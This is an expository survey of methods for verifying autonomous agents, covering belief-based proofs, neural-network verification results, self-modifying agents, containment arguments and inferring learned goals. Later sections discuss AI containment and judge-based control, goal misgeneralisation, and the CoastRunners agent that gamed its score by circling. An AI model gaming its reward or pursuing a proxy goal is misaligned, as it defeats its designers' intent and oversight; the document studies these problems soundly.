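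The third property concerns an ordinary algorithm, so Dennis and her colleagues proved it in Event-B, a formal modelling language, rather than with AJPF. Together, the four properties cover the steps from the belief that the battery is low to the order to drive. They do not show that this belief forms when the battery needs charging, and Dennis notes that one would ideally analyse the battery monitor too.

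Suppose that a full battery carries the rover 1,000 metres, the charger may be up to 300 metres away, and the monitor reports "low" at 20%. If the rover is 300 metres away when it gets this report, it correctly turns back at once but stops 100 metres short of the charger, even though all four properties hold. A 35% threshold would let it reach the charger, but would also interrupt searches near the charger unnecessarily. Whether the charge is too low to continue depends on the distance to the charger, so no single threshold is correct everywhere.

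A false belief does harm only if the agent still holds it when a choice depends on it. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) gives the example of a toy car whose goal is to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The turn is safe if the other car is fast, because it will be gone in time, but causes a collision if it is slow. The toy car cannot observe speed, but it is convinced that red cars are fast and blue ones slow. Its sensor swaps the two colours at a distance, so at first it takes a fast car for a slow one and a slow car for a fast one. It has to drive forward one step before it can turn, and by then it is close enough to see the colour correctly, so it drops the false belief and makes the right decision.

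Rakow calls a system autonomous-decisive if it always does what it currently believes to be best and achieves its goals by doing so. She proves that a computer can determine whether such a system is possible for a given set of goals, possible beliefs and built-in knowledge. The answer depends on a model of the world that the designers write in advance. The same sensor would cause a crash if the junction were one step nearer, and the answer doesn't apply if the real road has fast blue cars that the model lacks.

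There is no settled method of checking an agent's beliefs about realistic surroundings. An IEEE working group wrote in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that it is unclear how to verify that an agent's simplified picture of its surroundings matches them. The group also pointed to "unknown unknowns", features of the world that the designers did not anticipate and so could not have included in any model.

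### Joining a decision proof to a proof about motion

Cruise control is a more favourable case, because the physics is simple. The KeYmaera proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor sets limits for each car. The car in front may do anything between braking at its maximum rate B and accelerating at its maximum rate A. The car behind has three options. It may always brake, at a rate of at least b. It may remain stationary if it has already stopped. And it may choose any acceleration it likes if the following condition holds:

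x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

Here x and v are position and speed, the subscripts f and l mark the following and leading cars, and ε is the longest reaction time. The right-hand side is where the leader stops if it brakes as hard as possible. The left-hand side is where the follower stops if it accelerates as hard as possible for the whole reaction time before braking. During that time it travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v_f + Aε, and it then needs another (v_f + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding both distances to x_f gives the left-hand side.

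The combined argument has three links:

1. The agent accelerates only if it believes that it is safe to do so. AJPF proved this from the agent's program.
2. The agent believes that it is safe only if the condition holds. The researchers assumed this.
3. If the cars keep to the limits, they do not collide. KeYmaera proved this from the equations of motion.

The formula in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* illustrates how much depends on the second link. As printed, it lacks the term εv_f, the distance the car covers at its current speed before it reacts, probably because of a copying error. If a programmer used this shorter formula with both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, A = 2, b = 5, B = 10 (all in metres per second squared) and ε = 0.5 seconds, it would accept any gap above 45.4 metres, whereas the full formula requires more than 66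 metres. At 50 metres the agent would believe that it was safe and accelerate. If the leader then braked hard, the follower could hit it at up to about 46 km/h. AJPF's proof would still be valid, because to the agent "safe" is a percept that is either present or absent.

The second weak point is between the first link and the third. The researchers conclude that their agent keeps to the limits in the motion proof, but the property they report, □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe), supports this only for acceleration. When the safety condition fails, a moving car has to brake. A car that held its speed instead would satisfy the property but could hit the car in front. The agent has a plan to brake when it stops believing that it is safe, but the later check of its braking required only that it eventually brake or become safe again. The motion proof allows it ε seconds. AJPF cannot express that deadline,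 so another method is needed to show that the agent reasons and the brakes respond in time.

Both weaknesses were found because the links were written down separately, so neither is an argument against combining proofs. The IEEE working group considers this kind of combination difficult in general. To stop ten feet from a pedestrian, for example, a system has to detect the pedestrian in a signal, decide what to do, and carry out the decision, and engineers describe each step in different terms.

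### How often a false belief matters

No sensor is always correct, so in practice the second link holds with some probability. Suppose that a verified agent is unsafe only when it misses an obstacle, and that this happens once in 10,000 encounters on average. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no miss in 10,000 of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. A hundred vehicles that each meet a hundred obstacles a day reach this figure in a single day. To bring it down to 1%, the chance of a miss per encounter would have to fall to about one in a million.

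The decision proof shows that the system is unsafe only when it misses an obstacle. This doesn't change any of these numbers, but it lets engineers turn a safety requirement on the whole system into a requirement on its sensors. The IEEE working group gives the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major roads in daylight. If the vehicle meets one obstacle an hour and every miss causes an accident, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 100 accidents per million hours, so the miss rate must be more than a hundred times lower.

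Errors are rarely independent. Fog, low sun or a dirty lens can affect every encounter on the same day. In an extreme case, the sensor misses everything on one day in 10,000 and nothing on the others. The average miss rate is the same as before. Over 100 days with 100 encounters each, the chance of at least one miss is now only about 1%, but a bad day brings 100 misses in a row. The expected number of misses is one in both cases. Comparing only the chance of a perfect record would favour the sensor whose misses cluster, because that measure ignores how many misses occur when it fails.

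Shared causes of failure weaken backup systems the most. Suppose a vehicle has two sensors that each miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, and it brakes if either detects something. If the errors are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. But if just 1% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds both, they fail together about once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference. Similarly, thirty camera images of one obstacle do not provide thirty independent chances to detect it, because whatever hid it in the first image probably hides it in the rest.

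### Proofs about neural networks that see

Many agents get their beliefs from a neural network that interprets camera images, and since 2020 researchers have held an annual competition for programs that prove things about such networks. The most common property is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and require that

every x with |x − x₀| ≤ δ in each pixel gets the same label as x₀

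There are too many such images to test them all, so a verifier works with ranges of values instead. For example, a tiny network might have an input x between −1 and 1, two inner units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the verifier first finds that each inner unit lies between 0 and 1. This only shows that y lies between 0 and 2, so the verifier splits the input range at zero. If x is negative or zero, then h₁ = 0, and if x is positive, then h₂ = 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so it stays below 1.5 for every input.

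The first attempt failed because it treated h₁ and h₂ as if both could be 1 at once. The best tools use linear formulas to track how such values are related, which gives tighter ranges, and they split only where they must. But each split can double the work, and a large network has many places to split.

#### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or about 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

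These figures show progress on small networks such as ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and takes five numbers as input. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The figures do not mean that most networks are robust, because the organisers' problems include artificial ones with built-in counterexamples and others from which the easy cases had been removed.

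The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, NeuralSAT had 94, and the winner had one. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they settle disagreements between tools by running the network on the claimed counterexample. If every tool wrongly reports a proof, nobody notices, which is why one set of problems contains counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find. Eventually, the organisers would like each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

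#### Robustness is not sight

A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is stable under small changes, even though it misses every pedestrian. Robustness problems avoid this by starting from images that people have labelled, but the proof then covers only small changes to those images. One network in the competition, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classifies 83.54% of unaltered test images correctly. For 66.04% of test images, it is provably correct even when each colour value shifts by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. It misclassifies about one unaltered image in six, and a robustness proof cannot correct those errors.

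These changes are also very small. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, but a real robot moves much further between images. Rain, a new viewing angle or a half-hidden sign can alter most of the pixels, which puts the image far outside the proven range.

One network trained on German traffic signs recognised 96.45% of German test images, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, although the test included only types of sign that also exist in Germany. Proofs about small changes to German images would not have predicted this drop.

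The underlying obstacle is that nobody can write the desired property, "the network reports a pedestrian if and only if there is one", as a formula. That would require an exact definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and engineers use a network largely because they lack such a definition.

One partial solution is to specify images by the conditions that produce them. In another set of competition problems, one network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for a small range of distances and surroundings. This comes much closer to proving that perception is correct. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and showing it was false in 12. The eight proofs cover only scenes that the first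 network can generate, so their relevance to real driving depends on how closely those scenes resemble real roads.

### How much of the world to model

Fisher and colleagues verify an agent's choices because they consider a complete proof about the agent and its surroundings impossible. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, they explain that a coarse model may be far from the real system, while a detailed one soon becomes too complicated to analyse, and neither is certain to be accurate. They therefore keep assumptions about the world as separate premises, as with the rescue robot.

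Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose the opposite emphasis in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers of a powerful AI system to build a mathematical model of how it affects the world, state which effects are acceptable, and produce a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system stays within those limits. Where certainty isn't possible, they would accept a bound on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme.

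The two camps agree that every guarantee about the world depends on assumptions, but they differ over how much to assume. A short list of premises is easy to inspect but supports only modest conclusions. A rich world model could support a claim that no proof about beliefs can establish, such as "this action will almost certainly not injure anyone", but someone has to justify the whole model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs can give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. The dangers that people worry about most, such as an engineered disease, depend on biology and human behaviour, for which he says no adequate models exist. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that are impractical to obtain. He also expects any AI capable of removing these obstacles to arrive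 too late to help.

Supporters can reply that a safety model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities, not predict it. The cruise control proof, for example, allows the leading car any acceleration between two limits. A model can likewise represent uncertainty by allowing a range of outcomes wherever the facts are unknown.

This reply is sound within limits, but a more cautious model also restricts what the machine can do. The calculation above assumed that the follower can always brake at 5 metres per second squared. On ice it might manage only 1, and then the proof does not apply. If the engineers put b = 1 into the condition to be safe in all weather, the required gap at 30 metres per second grows from 66 metres to about 451, even on dry roads. A car can measure the road surface and adjust. For an agent that can write to anyone and run any program, a model that allows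 for everything people might do in response would probably rule out nearly every useful action. The reply is strongest for machines with a narrow task and well-understood physics, while Dickson's case is strongest for agents with such a wide range of actions.

The results from 2026 fit this division. Some competition problems already have the form that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, on a very small scale. In one set, the task is to prove that a neural network keeps a simulated drone stable. The world model is another neural network, trained to approximate how the drone moves, so the proof concerns the approximation. In another set, the task is to determine whether a system that starts in a region marked as safe always stays there. Three tools settled all 12 problems and found that in six of them the system can leave the region. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for stating problems, can express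 properties that involve several networks or non-linear formulas, which the older format could not.

AI has begun to reduce the work of building verifiers. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This is some evidence against Dickson's expectation that AI will come too late to help, but only for the verifier, which is one of the three parts of the proposal. A faster verifier does not supply a world model or any evidence that the model is right. The models in the drone and safe-region problems have at most six variables.

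## Agents that learn new plans or change themselves

A proof about an agent covers only the program that was verified. If the agent later acquires a plan, changes its priorities or rewrites the code that chooses between plans, it is no longer running that program. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* warns that learning from experience can weaken or invalidate a system's initial verification. How much work the verifier must repeat depends on what changed and how the original proof worked.

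### A new plan

Suppose the go-home agent learns a fourth plan, taking a taxi, which has one step and no context condition. By the counting rules used earlier, this raises the number of possible runs from 165 to 790. The agent gets home without trying the taxi in only 69 of them. The 96 runs in which the agent used to give up now all continue with an attempt to take a taxi.

AJPF would have to search the new program from the start, because a successful search does not record why the property held. A proof by reasoning is easier to reuse. When the rescue robot gains a plan, for example, an engineer only has to check the new plan, however many the robot already has. The new plan must not let the robot conclude too early that it can leave, or remove a belief that this conclusion depends on.

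Liveness properties are easier to break. If the last step of a new plan for the goal "go home" is that same goal, the agent may keep adopting the plan and never arrive, even though every step is permissible.

A new plan may also respond to a new percept, such as the sight of a free taxi. The engineer must then add this percept to the verification environment, because otherwise AJPF will never execute the plan.

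Some agents continually invent plans, so nobody can check every plan before release. Fisher, Dennis and Webster left this case to future work in *Verifying autonomous systems*, where they hoped that an agent could reason about a new plan and check that it violated no important property. Two of the earlier proofs already cover plans that did not exist at the time of the check. The proof about the satellite agent uses a placeholder for every flight plan, and the proof about Ethan depends only on the plans' ethical labels. Both proofs guarantee what the agent does with a plan, but each new plan still needs its own check of whether the route is flyable or the field really is empty.

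### A new goal or priority

Changing an agent's priorities can alter its decisions even if its plans stay the same. For example, swapping the priority of the two plans in Dennis's small vehicle affects only the case in which it perceives both an obstacle and a path. Results about individual plans still hold after such a change, as does the evidence about sensors and motors, but the verifier has to recheck every property that depends on which plan the agent prefers.

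The checker can do this work in advance by trying every ranking of the principles, so that the result holds whichever ranking somebody later chooses. The four principles for emergency landings can be ranked in 24 ways, or 75 if ties are allowed, few enough to try them all. But ten principles have more than 100 million rankings with ties. Trying every ranking also gives weaker results, because the checker cannot show that the aircraft always puts people before property if some permitted rankings do the opposite.

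A new goal can also interfere with the old ones, as when the satellite tried to reach two positions at once. The requirement may also need revision. Once the go-home agent has to deliver a parcel on the way, "gets home each day" no longer describes acceptable behaviour, and repeating the old check would not reveal this. This all assumes that someone can list the agent's goals, which is rarely possible if they come from training.

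### A new decision procedure

The largest change is to the procedure that selects plans and responds to failures. For example, an engineer might replace the go-home agent's interpreter with one that rechecks context conditions while a plan is running. This would stop the agent from continuing to cycle in the rain, but it would also invalidate every result about the agent's choices, even though no plan has changed.

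When an agent changes, most of the verification results that still hold are about things outside it. With the method in *Verifying autonomous systems*, engineers who revise the agent need not repeat the reasoning about its environment. The motion proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor holds for any car that stays within the proof's limits, so a new cruise-control agent needs only a new proof that it keeps the car within them. Engineers can also replace the robot that lifts rubble without checking the searching robot again, as long as the messages between them stay the same. The written requirements can be reused only if the new program still has beliefs and intentions that a checker can look up. If a neural network takes over the decisions, the operators B and I may have nothing to refer to.

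Engineers can repeat a check before each release, but an agent that rewrites itself during operation would need an automatic check. The IEEE working group suggests that such a system should at least estimate how far a change has weakened its verification and alert its users. A more ambitious system might re-verify itself, for instance by running new simulations. The group notes that somebody would then have to verify the component that does this. Two results in logic also limit what any such component could achieve.

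### Why no checker works for every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a non-trivial question about the program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, as with "Does this program ever make the agent cycle in the rain?" The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has. Nor does it cover whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps, which anyone can check by running it for that many steps.

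Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the theorem with a program that defeats its own checker. Suppose that a checker always answered the question about cycling correctly. A programmer could put a copy of it inside a program that works as follows:

1. Run the checker on this program's own text.
2. If the result is "never cycles in the rain", cycle in the rain.
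3. If the result is "cycles in the rain", stay at home.

Either result is wrong, so no such checker can exist. The same argument works for any non-trivial question, because the program only has to behave like a known "no" example when the checker answers yes, and vice versa.

The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It still allows a checker that may answer "don't know". It also allows a model checker for agents with a limited number of states, because a small agent can't contain a copy of the checker that searches it. Every real computer is finite, so in principle a large enough search would settle any question about it. But a computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, and Melo and colleagues point out that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which must then be checked too. They suggest limiting a system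 to something like 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of 2^1,000,000. Even that is optimistic, because a checker that handled a million states a second would need about 38 billion years.

### Two readings of the theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Their proof uses a program that runs another program and then harms people, so it does harm only if the other program stops. A procedure that could always predict harm could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible.

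The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it concerns all programs. To apply it to a single machine, the paper assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes the first assumption because engineers could build a machine that does not run arbitrary programs. It adds that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

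A machine that runs arbitrary programs may still be safe if those programs cannot perform the harmful operation. A web browser runs code from any site, and its designers try to keep that code away from the user's files. They can investigate whether they succeeded by studying the browser, without analysing every web page.

The conclusion also depends on a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control procedure to let a program run if and only if it does no harm, so a procedure that blocks a harmless program has failed. They write that in practice we must accept a small but positive error rate. Their proof does not rule out a procedure that errs only by blocking harmless programs. A procedure can do this by blocking every program it cannot prove harmless, though it may block so many that the machine is useless.

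Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs. They argue that formal verification works for tasks such as train scheduling, but that a restricted machine could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. CSER concedes that a system can be predictable in principle and still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

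The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, shows that a particular case can be solved even when no general procedure exists. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states, and no procedure can identify it for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

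*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. If so, some questions about such a system have no general method of solution, but specific questions, such as whether it can ever open a particular valve, may still be answerable.

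#### Agents built from checked parts

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build AI systems from a few components with a proven property, combining them only in ways that preserve it, rather than try to judge finished systems of arbitrary design. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, each proven to have the property by the way it was built.

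Their main example puts a judge program behind a neural network. The judge examines each input and output, and replaces any output it rejects with a default it accepts, so the combined system never produces an output the judge would reject. The proof does not depend on what the network has learned, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

The network must finish its computation, because otherwise the judge never receives an output. An ordinary feed-forward network always finishes, since it performs a fixed number of operations, but a language-model agent calls its model in a loop and may go on indefinitely. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to stop after a set number of steps, or give it a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward.

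The design also needs an acceptable default for every situation. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent option, and stopping its controller would be worse. A sensible version for aircraft would require each decision to finish in time while the agent keeps running. But the judge would then approve one output at a time and may miss harm that builds up. For example, it could approve each purchase of a train ticket while an agent stuck in a loop buys 500 of them.

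A guarantee that a program always halts makes its other properties decidable if its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, because one can run the program on all 2ᴸ of them. Melo and colleagues overstate this when they write that the guarantee makes other properties decidable in general. For example, a program could take a whole number and output "yes" if it is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and "no" otherwise. This program always halts, but Goldbach's conjecture is that it never outputs "yes", and mathematicians have been unable to settle that since 1742.

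They acknowledge that a decidable system may still be misaligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They show that developers can avoid the need for a universal checker, but not whether an agent built this way could be as capable as one built without such limits.

### An agent that approves its successor

In the design with a judge, the judge stays the same while the network behind it changes. Approving a replacement for the whole agent, including the part that checks proofs, is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent tiles if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same.

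Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent. If the agent could work out every choice a smarter successor would make, it would already be as capable as that successor, so it needs some general reason to trust those choices.

Take an agent that performs an action only if it has found a proof, in a logical system T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule, with the same T, but finds proofs faster. The agent can easily show that the successor will perform an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor, it must also get from "T proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe". If Prov(P) means "T proves P", then T itself has to prove

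Prov(P) ⇒ P

whenever P is a statement that some action is safe. This looks harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably believes what it proves. But according to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent T proves this formula only if it already proves P.

If T could prove the formula for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including an emergency landing on a crowd. A consistent system with a sensible definition of safety cannot do that. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, the agent can take the missing step only for actions that T proves safe anyway. It would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, so it would gain nothing from a successor that is better at finding them.

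Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." Suppose T proves Prov(P) ⇒ P. The following reasoning can take place inside T.

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L is. T can also verify its own proofs, so it proves that it proves L. Together these give a proof of P. Hence Prov(L) ⇒ Prov(P).
2. Combined with the supposition that Prov(P) ⇒ P, this gives Prov(L) ⇒ P.
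3. That formula is L itself, so T has now proved L.
4. T can verify this proof, which gives Prov(L).
5. From steps 2 and 4 it follows that P.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The obstacle arises when an agent must rely on proofs it has not seen, in a system no weaker than its own. Engineers who trust T can still approve the successor, because they can believe things that T does not prove. If the successor is small enough to check exhaustively, the search shows directly what it will do, so nobody has to trust its reasoning.

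### Ways around the obstacle, and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a simple workaround in which each successor uses a weaker system. T₀ is an ordinary system, T₁ is T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But each replacement uses up one level, and an agent that has reached T₀ cannot approve a successor in this way. An agent that started at T₁₀₀₀ and replaced itself every day would reach T₀ in less than three years. Each new version could also prove less than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

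Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids the decline by using a single system that contains an unspecified whole number κ. The system has a rule that if κ is above zero and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. This rule does not make the system unsound, because it has no effect when κ is 0, and if the system is sound for one value of κ, the rule is correct for the next.

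An agent of this kind acts only if it can prove that things will remain safe for κ generations. If its successor follows the same rule, the agent can infer that the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 generations, and its own generation brings the total to κ. Every generation can use the same system. However, each proof covers only a finite number of generations, though that number can be as large as one likes. This suits safety properties, which one can establish generation by generation, but not a goal that must be achieved "eventually", with no deadline.

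Removing that restriction carelessly would be dangerous, as the procrastination paradox illustrates. An agent must ensure that a button is eventually pressed, and it may leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself if it can prove that the button will be pressed. Suppose it trusts tomorrow's version completely. It can reason that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button will be pressed, so the button will be pressed and it doesn't need to press it today. Every later version can reason the same way, so the button is never pressed.

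Another option is to let the agent rewrite everything except the part that demands a proof in T for each action. We can then easily show that every successor still contains this part. But the agent can never improve its logic, and the people who chose T have to vouch that what it proves is true. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes something similar for programs that can inspect and modify themselves while running. Every modification would have to carry a proof, so that we could prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. Amin argues that progress in verification and in language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

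Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle, because they can act on high confidence in a successor without proving that its reasoning is sound. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but notes that he did not show that they would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several that follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it made its observations. These results show when an agent would choose to preserve its properties, but someone still has to establish that the first agent's properties are the right ones.

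Current self-modifying agents mostly rely on tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code, producing a branching tree of versions. Earlier systems favoured the versions that scored best on software engineering benchmarks, on the assumption that these would also produce the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score often does not match its potential for further improvement. A benchmark score also provides little assurance about safety. Because every edit creates a new program, the cautious tester who restarts the count of successful trials after each repair would have to restart it after each edit as well, and an agent that edits itself frequently would never accumulate many successful trials.

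## Agents whose goals are learned from data

When AJPF checks that a vehicle stops whenever it believes there is an obstacle, it looks for "obstacle" in the agent's store of beliefs. A trained network has no such store. Its parameters are unlabelled numbers, and so are its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. Before a verifier can write "B obstacle" about a network, someone has to define what in the network counts as believing that there is an obstacle. Two people who define this differently may disagree about whether the same network satisfies the same formula.

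### What would count as a belief or a goal

One proposal is to look for an agent's beliefs in its network's activations. An engineer could run a driving network on thousands of pictures, some with an obstacle and some without, and train a small program called a probe to detect the obstacles from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about obstacles, but not that the network uses it. Another probe might detect the time of day from the same activations, even if the time makes no difference to how the car drives.

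In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four conditions for counting a pattern of activations as a belief. The pattern should usually be accurate, fit with the network's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the network does. An engineer can test the last condition by changing the pattern directly. If a car controlled by the network brakes on an empty road when the engineer switches the pattern to "obstacle", the network uses the pattern. A pattern can meet these conditions to different degrees, so "B obstacle" may be only partly true of a network, but AJPF's property language allows only true and false.

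Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) argues that a system has a belief or a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief or goal. We do not have to find either of them inside the system. Dennett thought that the patterns behind such predictions were real, because anyone who ignored them would predict much less. Sceptics go further and regard goals as only an observer's shorthand. In their view, a network turns inputs into outputs, and saying that it wants to get home is no more literal than saying that a river wants to reach the sea.

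If the sceptics are right, there is no goal to verify, and requirements for networks should mention only actions and outcomes. This position is workable, but verifiers could no longer distinguish the car with a false belief about the speed limit from the car with bad priorities. Experiments can settle part of the dispute. If researchers change one pattern in a network, and its choices in many unrelated situations change as they would if it had a new goal, then calling that pattern a goal does more than summarise past behaviour. If no pattern has this effect, the sceptics may be right.

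### Two goals that pass the same tests

Suppose a developer replaces the go-home agent's plans with a network trained on simulated journeys. In the simulator, the agent's home is always beside the last stop on the line. At least two goals would then earn a perfect score.

| Situation | If the goal is to get home | If the goal is to reach the last stop |
|---|---|---|
| Test: the trains are running | Take the train to the last stop | Take the train to the last stop |
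| Test: the trains are delayed | Take the bus to the last stop | Take the bus to the last stop |
| Test: no trains or buses | Cycle to the last stop | Cycle to the last stop |
| In use: the line now continues past home | Get off at home | Stay on the train |

By the 3/n rule, ten thousand successful journeys in this simulator would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But an agent with the second goal would miss its home on every train journey along the longer line. A test with a longer line would reveal the difference, if the tester thought of it. Other goals would still be possible, such as going to the address in the settings or getting off where most passengers do, and each needs its own test.

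A tester with unlimited time could try every situation. Even that would leave the goal open, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They were writing about machines that infer people's preferences, but their argument also applies to people who infer a machine's. It uses three definitions:

- A policy π gives the agent's action in every state.
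- A reward function R gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. For example, at least four explanations perfectly fit an agent that catches the bus when it rains and cycles when it is dry.

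| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To get home quickly and dry | It takes the best action |
| To get home late and wet | It takes the worst action by its own standard |
| To catch the bus in rain and cycle in dry weather, for their own sake | It takes whatever scores highest at that moment |
| Nothing; every action has the value 0 | It catches the bus in rain and cycles in dry weather regardless |

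The second explanation comes from reversing both halves of the first. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so an agent that competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that incompetently pursues the opposite.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, and it tends to favour the explanations that contain the least information about the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the second explanation is only two minus signs longer than the first. The third and fourth are a few instructions longer than the policy itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because every explanation yields the policy after a short calculation. A realistic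 account of an imperfect agent will probably be longer, because it has to include both what the agent wants and how it falls short.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest because program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily.

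#### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions that observation cannot supply. People already rely on shared assumptions about what others want, which is why they often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally. Many methods assume that the agent is nearly rational and that its mistakes are random. This rules out the agent that wants to be late and wet, but mistakes that follow a pattern are then read as preferences. For example, an agent that misses trains because it always underestimates the walk to the station would appear to want to miss them.

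It is safer to assume that networks are nearly rational than that people are, because training selects for competence. But we can't infer from this what a network is competent at. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent never finished the course because it found it could score highly by driving in circles, crashing as it went. Its designers had chosen the score themselves but still misjudged what behavior it would reward.

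A verifier with the complete policy doesn't need the goal as long as the agent stays the same, because she already knows what it will do everywhere. But the goal matters if a developer improves the planner so that it always takes the best action by the agent's own standard. The agent that wanted to get home quickly then behaves as before, while the one that wanted to be late starts to succeed. In practice the verifier has only a sample of the policy, so she also faces the problem of the last stop.

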